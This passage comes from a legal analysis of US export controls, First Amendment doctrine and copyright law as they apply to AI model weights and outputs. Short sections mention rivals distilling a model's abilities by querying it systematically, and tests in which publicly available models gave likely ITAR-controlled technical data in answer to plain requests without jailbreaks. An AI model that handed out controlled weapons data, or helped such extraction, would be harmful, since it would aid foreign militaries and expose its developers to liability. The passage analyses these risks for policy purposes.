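BIS had also been telling companies the opposite for years. Mayer Brown cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, saying that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. The cloud industry has relied on them ever since, and all three were still on BIS's website when Lutnick sent the letter. BIS can change its advice, but a company that read the website on the morning of 12 June would have concluded that it could sell foreigners access to a hosted model without a licence.

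The Harvard essay also compares a model's answers to object code. A company in Seattle can give a foreign employee a compiled program without making a deemed export, even though a patient engineer could work backwards from it to something like the source code. If that possibility doesn't turn object code into a release of source code, it is hard to see why the possibility of extracting a model's abilities from its answers should turn those answers into a release of the model. The argument is good for foreigners in Seattle but weaker for those in Toronto, because the exclusion for object code belongs to the deemed-export rule, and emailing a compiled program to Canada is an ordinary export. A simpler argument works for a user in Toronto, whose session doesn't export the model because Anthropic doesn't send it, compiled or otherwise.

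Commerce's best reply is that selling enough answers can amount to handing over the model, because a rival can train an imitation on them, a process called distillation. Anthropic itself has warned that DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories have extracted abilities from its models by querying them systematically. The reply has some force, since a rival that wants Fable's abilities doesn't particularly need Fable's exact weights. But it applies only to customers who query in bulk and train on the results, not to an accountant who asks forty questions about spreadsheets. Distillation might justify a licence for very large volumes of queries, or a duty to detect and stop them, but it doesn't justify a licence for each foreign user.

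The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS regulate remote access to items it controls. The House passed the bill in January 2026, and it was still pending at the end of June. Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown both take the bill as a sign that BIS now lacks this power, since otherwise there would be little need to grant it. The bill is decent evidence of what the House believed, but legislators sometimes pass a bill just to remove doubt, and only one chamber has passed this one.

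Anthropic could argue that Fable falls outside the EAR because widely available software counts as published, a defence the Harvard essay calls plausible. Hundreds of millions of people could use Fable, but they could get only its answers. None of them could copy the model and pass it on, so it is difficult to describe it as available "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". A hosted model fits the exclusion for published material about as badly as it fits the definition of a release, in both cases because users never receive the model itself.

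Another statute would probably not have served Commerce better. The Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover certain cloud services, but the statute behind them bars controls on "informational materials", and Legion's complaint argued that Fable and its outputs fall into that category.

Rozenshtein thought the government's legal position was at least plausible, but was writing on 15 June, the day before Bloomberg published the letter. Now that the letter is public, the claim that access is a release looks weak. For it to hold, BIS would have to abandon its advice on cloud software, and a court would have to accept that a model can be released to someone who never receives any part of it.

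### When the answer is the controlled item

Export law could also cover hosted models through their outputs. The EAR defines technology by what the information can be used for. If a model's output contains information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, such as equipment for cyberattacks, the output may be technology. Rozenshtein raised this possibility in June. This approach avoids the difficulty about release, because the user receives the output.

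It doesn't justify the June order, though. Lutnick named two models but no particular outputs, and he didn't identify any controlled item that the outputs would help someone build. The Harvard essay also points out that the order covered answers nobody had yet asked for, and access to those is at most potential.

As a general account of the law, the output theory is much stronger. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues for it and extends it to the State Department's rules on weapons (ITAR). These rules control "technical data", meaning information needed to design, produce or operate defence articles. The definition doesn't mention who or what produced the information, and a schematic for missile guidance is as dangerous when it comes from a chatbot as when it comes from a leaked document.

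The article reports tests by the Law Reform Institute, which worked with an expert who used to do classification analyses for the State Department office that administers ITAR. They asked publicly available models from four leading American developers about several categories of the US Munitions List, the official list of defence articles. Every model produced information that would likely count as controlled technical data in at least one category. The testers asked plainly, without jailbreaks, so a determined adversary could probably have got more.

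A result in "at least one category" is compatible with failure in all the others, and the Institute presents the work as a proof of concept. It has not said which categories it tested, to avoid showing people where to look, so outsiders can't repeat the tests. Nobody built anything from the answers. A design for a radar component can look controlled to an expert and still not work, which would limit its use to a foreign army. The tests are therefore good evidence that developers have a legal problem, but weaker evidence of a military one.

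Both ITAR and the EAR exempt public information, so a developer might argue that its model's outputs are exempt because they only repeat training data, much of which came from the public internet. Many outputs will qualify, but the Just Security article gives three reasons why some won't. First, a model can combine scattered facts into guidance that no single source contains. Second, ITAR's exemption is narrower than the EAR's and depends on specific channels, such as bookstores, libraries and university research, so a fact found on a website may be exempt under one regime and not the other. Third, an answer to one person's prompt isn't a publication just because anyone could have asked. The first reason is the most important, but also the hardest to apply, because someone has to decide when a summary of public facts has become new technical data.

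It is also unclear who the exporter is. Under the EAR, the exporter is the person in the United States with the authority to "determine and control the sending of items out of the United States". The user abroad receives the item, so they can't be the exporter. The article concludes that the exporter must be the company that developed the model, runs it and gave the user access. Civil liability under export law is strict, so the government doesn't have to prove fault, and a company could be liable even if the user jailbroke its model.

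A provider could reply that it determines very little, since the user chooses the subject, the model composes the answer, and no employee sees the design before it leaves. That is fair, but the provider built this system and could have built it differently, with other filters or stricter checks on customers. Control is harder to assign when another company turns a hosted model into a product. If an American start-up builds an engineering assistant on someone else's model and sells it overseas, the start-up picked the customers and the developer trained the model, so each arguably controlled the sending. The State Department and BIS had given no authoritative guidance on these questions when the article appeared.

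Whoever the exporter is, compliance would be very difficult. Classifying a single piece of technical information can take an expert hours, and the result depends on the recipient's nationality and location, which users can fake. Refusing every question that touches a controlled field would make a model useless to much of aerospace, electronics and advanced manufacturing. The article recommends focusing on the most sensitive technologies, expecting imperfect compliance elsewhere, and considering what foreign models already offer.

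### Three transactions

Suppose an engineer at a California laboratory sends a closed model's weights to a colleague at the next desk. If the colleague is a US citizen or permanent resident, there is no export. If the colleague was born in India, later became a permanent resident of Canada, and is in the US on a work visa, the transfer is very probably a deemed export to Canada. The same is true if the engineer sends only the server password and the colleague uses it to open the file. The laboratory probably doesn't need a licence, because BIS isn't enforcing 4E091 and no other entry on the list was written for weights. But an "is informed" letter can impose a licence requirement immediately. For two weeks in June, Anthropic needed permission to share its newest models with its own foreign staff.

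Suppose the laboratory instead posts the same weights on a public website and lets anyone copy them. The weights are then published, and the EAR no longer applies to them, whoever downloads the file. So a company might need permission to give its weights to one Canadian, but need none once it has given them to everybody, including the military-intelligence services that section 744.22 covers. The usual justification is that trying to control what is already public is futile and harms research. That makes sense after release but is less convincing beforehand, when the developer is still deciding and a control could still work. Commerce could try to intervene at that point with an "is informed" letter, since the weights are not yet published, but forbidding publication raises free-speech questions that restricting a chip sale does not. If the developer's terms forbid downloaders to redistribute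 the file, the weights may not count as published even once posted.

In the third transaction, a user in Russia asks a hosted American model for the design of a military radar and gets a detailed one. The design has been sent abroad, but the weights haven't, and on the ordinary reading of "release" the model hasn't been released either. Because the radar is military, ITAR governs, and the first question is whether the design was already in the public domain. If the model paraphrased a textbook from a university library, there is no violation. If the design contains something that no publication does, and would count as technical data, the provider has probably made an illegal export without knowing it. Sending the same design to a Canadian in Canada might need no licence.

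Where the model runs matters more than where the user is. If a foreign researcher in Texas had asked for the design, the answer would still be a deemed export. ITAR would treat it as an export to every country where the researcher has held citizenship or holds permanent residency, as Boston College's *Key Definitions* explains, whereas the EAR considers only the most recent citizenship or permanent residency. If the user in Russia had instead downloaded an open-weight model and run it on a machine in Moscow, nobody in the United States would have sent the design to anyone, because the model would have produced it in Russia. The EAR didn't cover the weights either, because they were published.

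### What is left to control once weights are public

*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still reduce the risk after a model's weights are published, but only at the right chokepoints.

Before publication, the weights are a file on a company's servers, which export law handles well. BIS could write a classification for the most dangerous models, with technical criteria that developers can read in advance. Mayer Brown suggests ECCN 0Y521, a holding category for items that BIS has not yet classified permanently. A new classification would still need to address the exclusion for published material, or a developer could escape the classification by publishing the weights.

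Once a model's weights are published, anyone can copy them, so the obvious thing left to control is hardware. Running a large model still takes advanced chips, and the United States already restricts exports of those chips to China. Chip controls work the same way whether the weights are American or Chinese, open or stolen. However, a foreign company can rent chips over the internet instead of buying them, and under BIS's advice on cloud services, renting isn't an export. The Remote Access Security Act could close that gap.

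Hardware controls can make it expensive for a foreign government to run thousands of copies of a large model at once, but they do much less against a single attacker with one copy or a small model that fits on a laptop. They also can't stop anyone in the United States from downloading Chinese weights. That is an import, so any restriction would have to come from another law.

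## Are weights or outputs protected speech?

A company could challenge a US law that stops it from publishing a model's weights, mainly by arguing that the law violates the First Amendment, which forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech". A chatbot's maker or users could make much the same argument against a law on what the chatbot may answer. Courts have not settled either question, although they have been deciding similar cases about software since the 1990s.

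### Coverage, protection and scrutiny

Judges in free-speech cases ask whether the First Amendment applies to the activity at all (coverage) and, if so, whether it protects the activity from the particular law (protection). Kicking someone in the shins isn't covered, even if the kicker means to make a point. A newspaper article that gives tomorrow's route for a troopship is covered because it is speech, but a court would probably still let the government block its publication.

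The standard a law has to meet depends on the answer to the first question and on what the law targets.

| Standard | When courts usually apply it | What the law needs |
|---|---|---|
| Rational basis | The activity isn't speech | A legitimate aim and a reasonable connection to it |
| Intermediate scrutiny | The law targets what something does and limits speech as a side effect | A substantial aim unrelated to suppressing expression, and no more restriction than that aim requires |
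| Strict scrutiny | The law targets speech because of its content | A compelling aim and narrow tailoring to it |

Governments nearly always win under rational basis and usually lose under strict scrutiny. Intermediate scrutiny is easier to satisfy than its wording suggests, because the government doesn't have to choose the least restrictive method available.

A prior restraint is a rule that stops speech before anyone hears it, typically by requiring a licence or a court order. Courts presume prior restraints are unconstitutional, partly because an official who refuses permission in private may never have to defend the refusal. If weights are speech, a law requiring a licence to publish them is a prior restraint. A law that makes the developer pay damages after publication is not, though it could still be unconstitutional for other reasons.

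### What the encryption cases decided

Daniel Bernstein developed an encryption algorithm called Snuffle while he was a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley. Export rules required him to get the State Department's permission before sharing it. *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) recounts that the department refused permission for both the source code and the academic paper describing it. Bernstein sued and won. The trial judge held that source code is speech and suggested that object code, the machine-readable version, is too.

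In 1999 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, also ruled for Bernstein, but more narrowly. It relied on evidence that cryptographers use source code to state ideas precisely and to check one another's work. It expressed no opinion on object code because the record had no evidence that anyone used it expressively. One judge dissented, calling encryption source code "a building tool". The court later agreed to rehear the case and withdrew its opinion, but the dispute ended before the rehearing. The opinion therefore has no legal force, though judges and lawyers still cite it often.

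*Junger v. Daley* (2000) involved the same export rules. A professor wanted to post encryption source code online to show how computers work. The Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming. It compared source code to a musical score, which most people also can't read. The court didn't consider how anyone was using the professor's code. It said a program's practical function matters later, when a court decides how much regulation to allow, and sent the case back for a lower court to apply intermediate scrutiny.

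In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the defendant had posted a program, in both source and object code, that unlocked the copy protection on DVDs. The Second Circuit held that both kinds of code can be speech when one programmer uses them to communicate with another, but said that a programmer's commands to a computer are never speech in the constitutional sense. The court still ruled against the defendant. It applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld the ban because it targeted the program's ability to make a computer decrypt a disc, regardless of what a reader might learn from the code.

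The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), the digital-rights group that represented Bernstein, summarises this history as "code is speech", which greatly overstates the results. Only the withdrawn *Bernstein* opinion held a restriction on code unconstitutional. *Junger* left the validity of the export rules open, and *Corley* upheld the restriction. These cases give an AI developer decent authority for arguing that the First Amendment covers code, but very little for arguing that it protects code from a particular restriction.

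### The gun files

On 12 February 2026 the Third Circuit, which hears federal appeals from New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Delaware, made First Amendment coverage harder to establish. Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes files that let anyone with a 3D printer make guns and gun parts, including the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol with no serial number. In July 2018 New Jersey's attorney general ordered the company to stop publishing such files for the state's residents. That November the state made it a crime to give an unlicensed person in New Jersey digital instructions that "may be used to program" a 3D printer to make a gun or gun part.

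Defense Distributed and the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, argued that all computer code is protected expression. The court rejected that argument in an opinion appended to Defense Distributed's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026). Judge Cheryl Krause wrote that the First Amendment can cover code, but that courts can't assume it does, because code is "inherently functional". Purely functional code with no expressive purpose, use or intent isn't covered.

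To sort one kind of code from the other, the court told judges to look at five things:

- the technical nature of the code, such as whether it is source code or object code
- how people use it in context
- who is communicating with whom, which might be a programmer with another person or a person with a machine
- what purpose the code serves
- what, if anything, it communicates.

Krause also explained why *Junger*'s comparison of code with music fails. Code can make something happen just by running, whereas nobody uses a score for a purely practical task. To use the law professor Orin Kerr's example, if the mere capacity to communicate were enough, the First Amendment would cover bank robbery, since robbing a bank can teach someone how to rob one. The court considered code closer to aeronautical charts, which the Ninth Circuit described as product-like tools in *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*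 (1991).

Defense Distributed lost because its complaint lacked detail. The company listed file formats without explaining which files the statute covered or what they conveyed, and it asserted that every file had technical, scientific, artistic and political value "in the abstract". It had declined the trial judge's invitation to add details. The court did not decide that gun files fall outside the First Amendment, and a better complaint about the same files might have survived.

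On 10 August 2026, Defense Distributed asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, arguing that the Third Circuit considers function at the wrong stage. Under *Junger*, a court first finds that communicative code is speech, then considers its function when judging the law. Under the Third Circuit's rule, a court can reject the claim because of the code's function before the state has to justify the law. The disagreement is spreading, since a federal judge in Florida adopted the five factors in another First Amendment case about code 15 days after the Third Circuit's decision.

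The petition is still pending. New Jersey at first waived its right to respond, but the Court requested a response on 24 September and the state filed its opposition on 25 November, according to the Supreme Court's docket for *Defense Distributed, et al., Petitioners v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026). The request suggests some interest, but the Court rejects most petitions, including many for which it has requested a response. This petition also raises a separate dispute about whether the case belonged in Texas, so the justices could take the case without deciding the question about code.

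### Do weights express anything?

The five factors lead to different answers for different releases. For example, a company might publish a large general-purpose model, while a university laboratory might train a small model to hide a flaw, then post the weights with a paper so that other researchers can try to find the flaw.

| Factor | Large general release | Small research release |
|---|---|---|
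| Technical nature | Billions of numbers that nobody can read | Fewer numbers, still unreadable without analysis |
| Use | People load the file and run it | Researchers examine it and test the paper's claims |
| Who communicates with whom | Mostly a person with a machine | Researchers with other researchers |
| Purpose | To produce outputs | To share a finding and let others check it |
| What it communicates | Almost nothing to someone who opens the file | Evidence for a scientific claim |

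The large release looks much like the purely functional code that the Third Circuit excluded from protection, while the small one looks more like Bernstein's code, which cryptographers could use for peer review. Many releases serve both purposes. For example, thousands of researchers might study an open model that millions of other people simply use. The Third Circuit didn't say how to weigh such a mixture.

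The relevant precedent also depends on where a case is brought. In New York, which is in the Second Circuit, a developer could cite *Corley*'s holding that even object code can be speech between programmers. In California, where many of the leading laboratories are, the closest precedent is the withdrawn opinion in *Bernstein*.

Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, argues that there is no general right to distribute weights. His article shows the source code of a toy model next to its weights. Anyone who knows a little Python can follow the code, but even an expert can't see what the weights mean. People use weights mainly to make a computer produce outputs, so he thinks their functional role outweighs their expressive one. One could object that scientific data is unreadable too, and courts might well protect a table of seismograph readings. Rozenshtein answers that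 weights mostly serve as instructions to a machine, even if they also compress information about the training text.

Rozenshtein concedes that distributing weights might itself be a protest, for example against AI regulation. The First Amendment would then apply, though a well-drafted law could still survive. More importantly, he concedes that people may have a right to use a model, just as the government couldn't ban a video game merely because its object code isn't speech. He thought this mattered little in 2024, since most users relied on hosted models and didn't need the weights. It matters more now because open-weight models are surging in popularity in the United States, as Vagle (2026) observes in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*.

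Peter Salib, Doni Bloomfield and Rozenshtein extend the argument to safety laws in Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, written while California was considering SB 1047. They add that an automated process, not a person, produces the weights, and that leading experts needed months even to begin interpreting a medium-sized model. The last fact helps both sides, because it shows that weights aren't ordinary communication but also that experts can learn something from them. Kerr's padlock example is the best reply to the point about learning. People can learn how a lock works by taking it apart, but that doesn't make every lock speech.

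Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, reaches the opposite conclusion. He distinguishes a language model's algorithms from its weights. The algorithms are instructions, which the government can regulate under intermediate scrutiny. The weights are data that represent a huge body of human speech. He argues that weights can be speech even though people can't read them, just as a song on a CD is speech even though nobody can read the marks on the disc. People also choose and arrange the speech used for training, and the Supreme Court has protected people who compile the speech of others. Paradis therefore argues that laws aimed at the size, development or dissemination of language models should face strict scrutiny.

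The comparison with a CD is the weakest part of this argument. A CD player reproduces the song that the musicians recorded, whereas a model run on a new prompt usually produces new text that its developer may never have imagined. Paradis acknowledges that models abstract from their sources far more than a recording does, but sees no reason in existing doctrine why that should matter. The Third Circuit has since supplied such a reason, at least in its own region, by asking what the code communicates and to whom.

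He has a better case when the training choices carry a recognisable viewpoint. He imagines one model trained only on Fox News transcripts and another trained only on MSNBC's. A law that banned the first and allowed the second would clearly target opinions, and the government could hardly defend it by saying that nobody can read the weights. Salib and colleagues would probably agree, since they accept that a law forbidding AI systems to criticise the government would be unconstitutional. A compute threshold is different because it applies to both models equally.

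Even scholars who separate algorithms from weights disagree about which deserves more protection. Paradis favors more protection for weights, whereas Mark and Scher (2025), in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, conclude that the First Amendment likely protects model algorithms but not weights.

EFF returned to "code is speech" in June 2026, when it criticised the government's order restricting foreigners' access to Anthropic's models. It argued mainly that people need good software to express themselves and that officials can easily abuse export controls. It accepted that real cybersecurity risks may justify limited, rational and evenhanded rules. This position is closer to that of Salib and colleagues than the slogan implies, because they also describe general AI systems as tools for expression and think such tools get some protection, though less than speech itself. *Bernstein* is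 also a poor comparison for the order, because Bernstein wanted to publish his code, while Anthropic was keeping its weights secret.

Rozenshtein's side has the better argument about ordinary releases of large models. The First Amendment is more likely to cover weights when researchers publish them to share a finding, or when a law singles out models for the views in their outputs.

### Licensing weights without waiting for the courts

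In a proposal published in October 2026, Vagle argues that any system for licensing weights should include First Amendment protections, even though he thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech.

If Congress leaves out the safeguards and courts later decide that weights are speech, they could strike down the whole licensing law, perhaps after a regulator has come to depend on it. Including the safeguards would only add some procedure if courts decide that weights aren't speech. Developers would benefit from them in the meantime, since a licensing office can be slow or vindictive whether or not it is licensing speech.

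Mark and Scher list safeguards that would make a licensing law easier to defend: clear standards, prompt decisions, court review, and a requirement that the government justify any refusal. These resemble the conditions the Supreme Court set for film censors in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). A censor had to either license a film quickly or go to court and prove that the film was unprotected.

For an AI model, the standard might be that testers could not get it to give substantial help with a biological weapon. The regulator would have a fixed number of days to test the model, then either issue the licence or ask a judge to uphold a refusal. The framework the Trump administration finished in August 2026 would fail the requirement for clear standards because the government has not published it. Salib and colleagues think SB 1047 was constitutional, but say officials could have made it unconstitutional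 by rejecting every safety certificate unread or by deliberately setting a standard that no developer could meet.

Deadlines are the hardest safeguard to adapt. A missed deadline in film censorship means that an audience sees a film it perhaps shouldn't have seen, but if an AI regulator misses one and the developer may then publish the weights, nobody can recall them. A longer deadline would reduce that danger but make the delay look more like censorship. Congress could allow a short extension for a model that has already failed one test, though a judge would still have to evaluate technical and possibly secret evidence quickly.

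### Who is speaking when a model answers?

A model has no First Amendment rights under current law, so anyone who challenges a rule on outputs has to identify a person or company whose rights the rule violates. *AI & the First Amendment* (2026), a slide deck on the Kentucky legislature's website, lists developers, companies that deploy AI, users, and people who share or listen to the outputs as possible rights holders. The main legal theories concern the developer, the user as a speaker, and the user as a listener.

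The theory that the developer is speaking starts from *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). Florida and Texas had passed laws limiting how social media companies could remove or demote users' posts. The Supreme Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not considered the full range of activities the laws covered. But the majority explained that a platform engages in expression when it compiles and arranges other people's posts according to its own standards, even if an algorithm does the sorting.

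From there the argument has three steps:

1. Choosing what to include in a collection of speech is itself expression.
2. An AI developer makes such choices when it selects training data, trains the model to follow certain values and decides what it will refuse.
3. The model's outputs carry out those choices, so a law that dictates the outputs interferes with the developer's expression.

The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE, 2026) made this argument with EFF and others in a brief supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its model Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance, and the Pentagon had designated the company a "supply chain risk". FIRE points out that Anthropic trains Claude on written principles and that changing those principles changes Claude's answers. It concludes that the government cannot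 force a developer to remove safeguards, just as it cannot force a newspaper to print an article.

The first two steps are fairly strong, but the third works much better for some outputs than for others. A refusal to help with surveillance reflects a decision that someone at Anthropic made, but an answer about a beetle's mating habits probably doesn't. Salib and colleagues give nearly the same example, and note that ChatGPT may name Paul as the best Beatle even if everyone at OpenAI disagrees. Justice Amy Coney Barrett raised a similar doubt in her *Moody* concurrence, asking whether any human has made the expressive choice if a platform's owners tell an AI tool to remove hateful posts and let it decide what is hateful.

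FIRE's theory would also protect a developer who refuses to add safeguards. If choosing safeguards is expression, a law that requires them interferes with expression as much as a demand to remove them. A developer could challenge a mandatory filter on bioweapon instructions with the same argument FIRE makes against the Pentagon. The government would have a far better reason for the filter, and might satisfy even strict scrutiny, but it would have to prove that in court.

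Anthropic won in August 2026 on narrower grounds. Associated Press' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports that the judge found the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for criticising its views on AI use, and that the government was expected to fight the ruling. Guariglia's *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (2026) also describes the decision as being about retaliation for protected speech. A company's public criticism of the government is speech under any theory, so the finding doesn't depend on whether Claude's outputs are speech. In 2025, at an early stage of *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a Florida judge declined to hold that a chatbot's output is speech.

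The user has a simpler claim to be the speaker when they use a model to help make a point and then publish the result. The model is then a tool like a camera or a word processor, and it doesn't matter that it chose some of the words or drew the picture. This theory requires a person to adopt the output as their own message, so it doesn't cover an answer that nobody has read or a command that an AI agent sends to another program. *Corley*'s rule about commands to a computer suggests that such a command isn't speech at all.

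*Kohls v. Bonta* shows how strong the user's claim can be. In July 2024, Christopher Kohls posted a parody campaign advertisement in which an AI-generated imitation of Kamala Harris's voice mocked her candidacy. That September, California passed AB 2839, which barred people from knowingly and maliciously distributing materially deceptive content about candidates in the months around an election. The law allowed parody with a label, but Kohls said a label of the required size would fill his screen.

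Judge John Mendez blocked most of the statute in October 2024 and ruled against it again in August 2025. The law regulated speech based on its content, so he applied strict scrutiny. He accepted that California had a serious interest in fair elections, but found that it had less restrictive options, including rebuttals and existing defamation law. Kohls had made and posted the video, and political parody already counted as speech, so Mendez didn't have to decide whether a machine's output is speech. A trial court's decision doesn't bind other judges, but the reasoning in this one applies to most laws that ban deceptive political content.

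Under the listener's theory, speech can be protected even if no human wrote it. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. The law violated the recipient's rights, whatever rights the foreign sender had. In *AI + 1A*, Barthold (2026) applies this principle to AI, arguing that Americans may encounter ideas "regardless of source" and judge them for themselves. On this argument, listeners' rights don't depend on the speaker's, and a chatbot's answers contain information and ideas, so a law that suppresses the answers restricts the listener.

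This is the best general theory for outputs, because it covers the answer about the beetle as well as the refusal. Its weak point is the second premise. *Lamont* involved literature that people had written, and a court could decide that a right to receive speech requires somebody to have spoken. Barthold responds in a later essay, *AI and the First Amendment* (2026), partly by arguing that if outputs aren't speech, the government may decide what answers people can get. Salib and colleagues accept that listeners have rights, but say that courts usually protect them through intermediate scrutiny. If they are right, a rule against detailed bioweapon instructions would probably survive and a rule against criticising the president would not.

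### Which kind of rule is at greater risk?

Rules on outputs carry the greater constitutional risk when they ban a category of otherwise lawful content. Some of the people they restrict are users like Kohls, whose right to speak is clear, and laws that target speech by its content normally face strict scrutiny. Rules on the model are safer because the government can argue that weights aren't speech and, if that fails, that the law targets what the model does. The court in *Corley* accepted the second argument when it upheld a ban.

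A ban on publishing weights could be struck down as a prior restraint, a risk that a ban on content may not carry. Suppose a law forbids anyone to release a model without a licence. If weights aren't speech, the law needs only a rational basis and will almost certainly survive. If they are, it is a prior restraint and may fail even if its purpose is excellent. The outcome depends mostly on whether the First Amendment covers weights, and then on whether the law includes the safeguards that Vagle and others want. A law that instead imposed a fine after a dangerous release would avoid the presumption against prior restraints, but the weights could not be recalled.

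It is usually easy to show that the First Amendment applies to a ban on content, at least once a person publishes the output, so the dispute is over whether the content falls into a category that governments may punish. Courts already let governments punish fraud, true threats and speech that forms part of a crime. Paradis, who wants strict scrutiny for rules on language models, accepts that existing law would support bans on AI-generated instructions for making illegal drugs or arranging a murder. Deceptive political content is much harder to ban, because false statements about politics aren't generally a crime and the boundary with satire is unclear.

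Courts have struck down some bans on sexual images and upheld others. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on computer-made child pornography that involved no real children, insofar as the ban covered material that wasn't legally obscene. In 2019, Vermont's highest court upheld a ban on publishing real people's intimate images without their consent, even under strict scrutiny. The forgeries covered by the Take It Down Act depict identifiable people, which makes that law easier to defend than the one in *Ashcroft*. But a forgery reveals no private fact, so the government would have to rely more on the humiliation and reputational damage it causes.

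Disclosure rules such as those in SB 53 raise a different problem because they make a company speak. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, warn that state disclosure mandates may violate the First Amendment and call California an early test case. A rule that makes a company report stolen weights should be easier to defend than one that makes it publish its opinion of its model's dangers, since the first requires only a fact.

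A rule on the model can also become a rule on content. If a licensing office rejects a model because its answers are not patriotic enough, the office is judging opinions, even though the licence formally covers the model's weights. Frazier (2026) makes a related point in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*, arguing that regulating the contents of the documents in which developers set out a model's values raises First Amendment problems. Testing whether a model helps with nerve agents is legally much safer, provided officials actually use the test for that purpose.

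If the Supreme Court takes Defense Distributed's case and adopts *Junger*'s rule, governments will find it harder to argue that publishing weights isn't speech. They could still distinguish weights from source code, which was all that *Junger* covered, and could still seek intermediate scrutiny for a law about dangerous capabilities. A ban on political deepfakes would be about as vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge as it is now.

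## How have copyright and privacy law treated weights?

The speech cases concern whether a government may stop someone from publishing weights. Copyright and privacy cases raise the more basic question of whether a weights file can itself be illegal. A songwriter whose lyrics are reproduced by a chatbot can object to the output, but can also argue that the model must contain the lyrics, so the company is keeping an unlicensed copy even when nobody is using the chatbot. Someone whose home address appears in a model's output can make much the same argument under privacy law.

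### How a model can contain a song

Memorisation means that a model can reproduce some of its training text. A model doesn't store text the way a hard drive does, as Verfassungsblog (2025) notes, yet it can return exact passages. When a language model runs, it gives every possible next token a probability. The surrounding program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The chance of getting a particular passage is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

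*P*(passage) = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ

A 50-token verse will come out about once in a quadrillion attempts if every token has a probability of 50%, and about 60% of the time if every token has a probability of 99%. Training raises these probabilities for text that appears many times in the training data, such as the lyrics of a hit song that hundreds of websites have copied.

The law professor Mark Lemley and the computer scientist A. Feder Cooper point out that copyright law has never had to decide whether information that might or might not produce a work is a copy of it. In *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models* (2026), they predict that under current law, US courts will most likely find a copy in the weights only if the work is straightforward to extract, a result they consider unsatisfying as policy. Lemley has represented AI companies in some of the US copyright cases, more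 than a hundred of which are pending.

### Lyrics in Munich, photographs in London

GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for songwriters, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs. On 11 November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled that OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o contained the lyrics, "reproducibly fixed in the models" (translation quoted by the law firm Taylor Wessing, 2025). Simple prompts were enough to extract the lyrics, and Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* reports that the probabilities of the memorised tokens were often close to 100%. The court thought it irrelevant that the weights hold probabilities instead of words.

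*Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI* (Meese, 2025) reports that the court found one reproduction of the lyrics in the model and another in its answers. The court held OpenAI responsible for the answers because users had only asked simple questions. OpenAI relied on the EU's exception for text and data mining, which lets people copy works they can lawfully access in order to analyse them. The court accepted that the exception covers copying to assemble a training set, but held that it does not cover lyrics that remain in the finished model. OpenAI said it would appeal.

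A week earlier, the High Court in London had ruled for Stability AI, the maker of the image generator Stable Diffusion, against the picture agency Getty Images. Getty had dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain. It had also dropped its copyright claim about outputs, as Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd* recounts. That left the claim that the weights were an "infringing copy" that Stability had imported into the country.

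Getty argued that the weights were an infringing copy because training the model would have infringed its copyright if Stability had done it in Britain. It didn't argue that the weights contained its photographs. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that something intangible, such as a weights file, can be an "article" under the statute. But she wrote that "an infringing copy must be a copy" (quoted in Barry Sookman's *Copyright infringement and AI insights from Stability AI v Getty*, 2025), and she found on the evidence that the weights had never stored any of Getty's pictures. She did find some trademark infringement, because early versions of the model had produced images with Getty's watermarks.

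Smith gave Getty permission to appeal in December 2025, saying the point had "potentially far-reaching ramifications for AI models" (Tobitt, 2025). The Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*.

The two courts disagree less than their results suggest. GEMA proved that particular lyrics were in the model, while Getty didn't try to prove that any particular photograph was. Smith's reasoning might have helped Getty if it had found a memorised photograph. She rejected the theory that weights are illegal because of how they were made, which the Munich court didn't need.

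If Getty wins its appeal, releasing model weights could carry more legal risk than hosting them. Taylor Wessing (2026) observes that Stability brings the weights into Britain only when people download them. The web version runs on servers abroad, so it would presumably not infringe. A company could then comply by withdrawing the download while still selling access to the same model.

### One melody in 176 attempts

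On 31 July 2026 the same Munich chamber ruled for GEMA against Suno, an American company whose model turns short prompts into songs. According to Conventus Law, Suno had trained the model on millions of recordings taken from YouTube, including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young". GEMA entered the lyrics, the title and a style, but nothing about the music. It repeated each prompt between 4 and 176 times and obtained recognisable versions of six compositions.

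Suno replied that its weights could not hold even 1% of the training data. This did not rebut GEMA's claim, which was only that the weights held six works. Suno also attributed the melodies to GEMA's prompts. The court answered that lyrics constrain where the stresses fall but don't determine a melody, so the melodies must have come from the model. It compared the model to an MP3 file, which still contains the song even though it discards detail.

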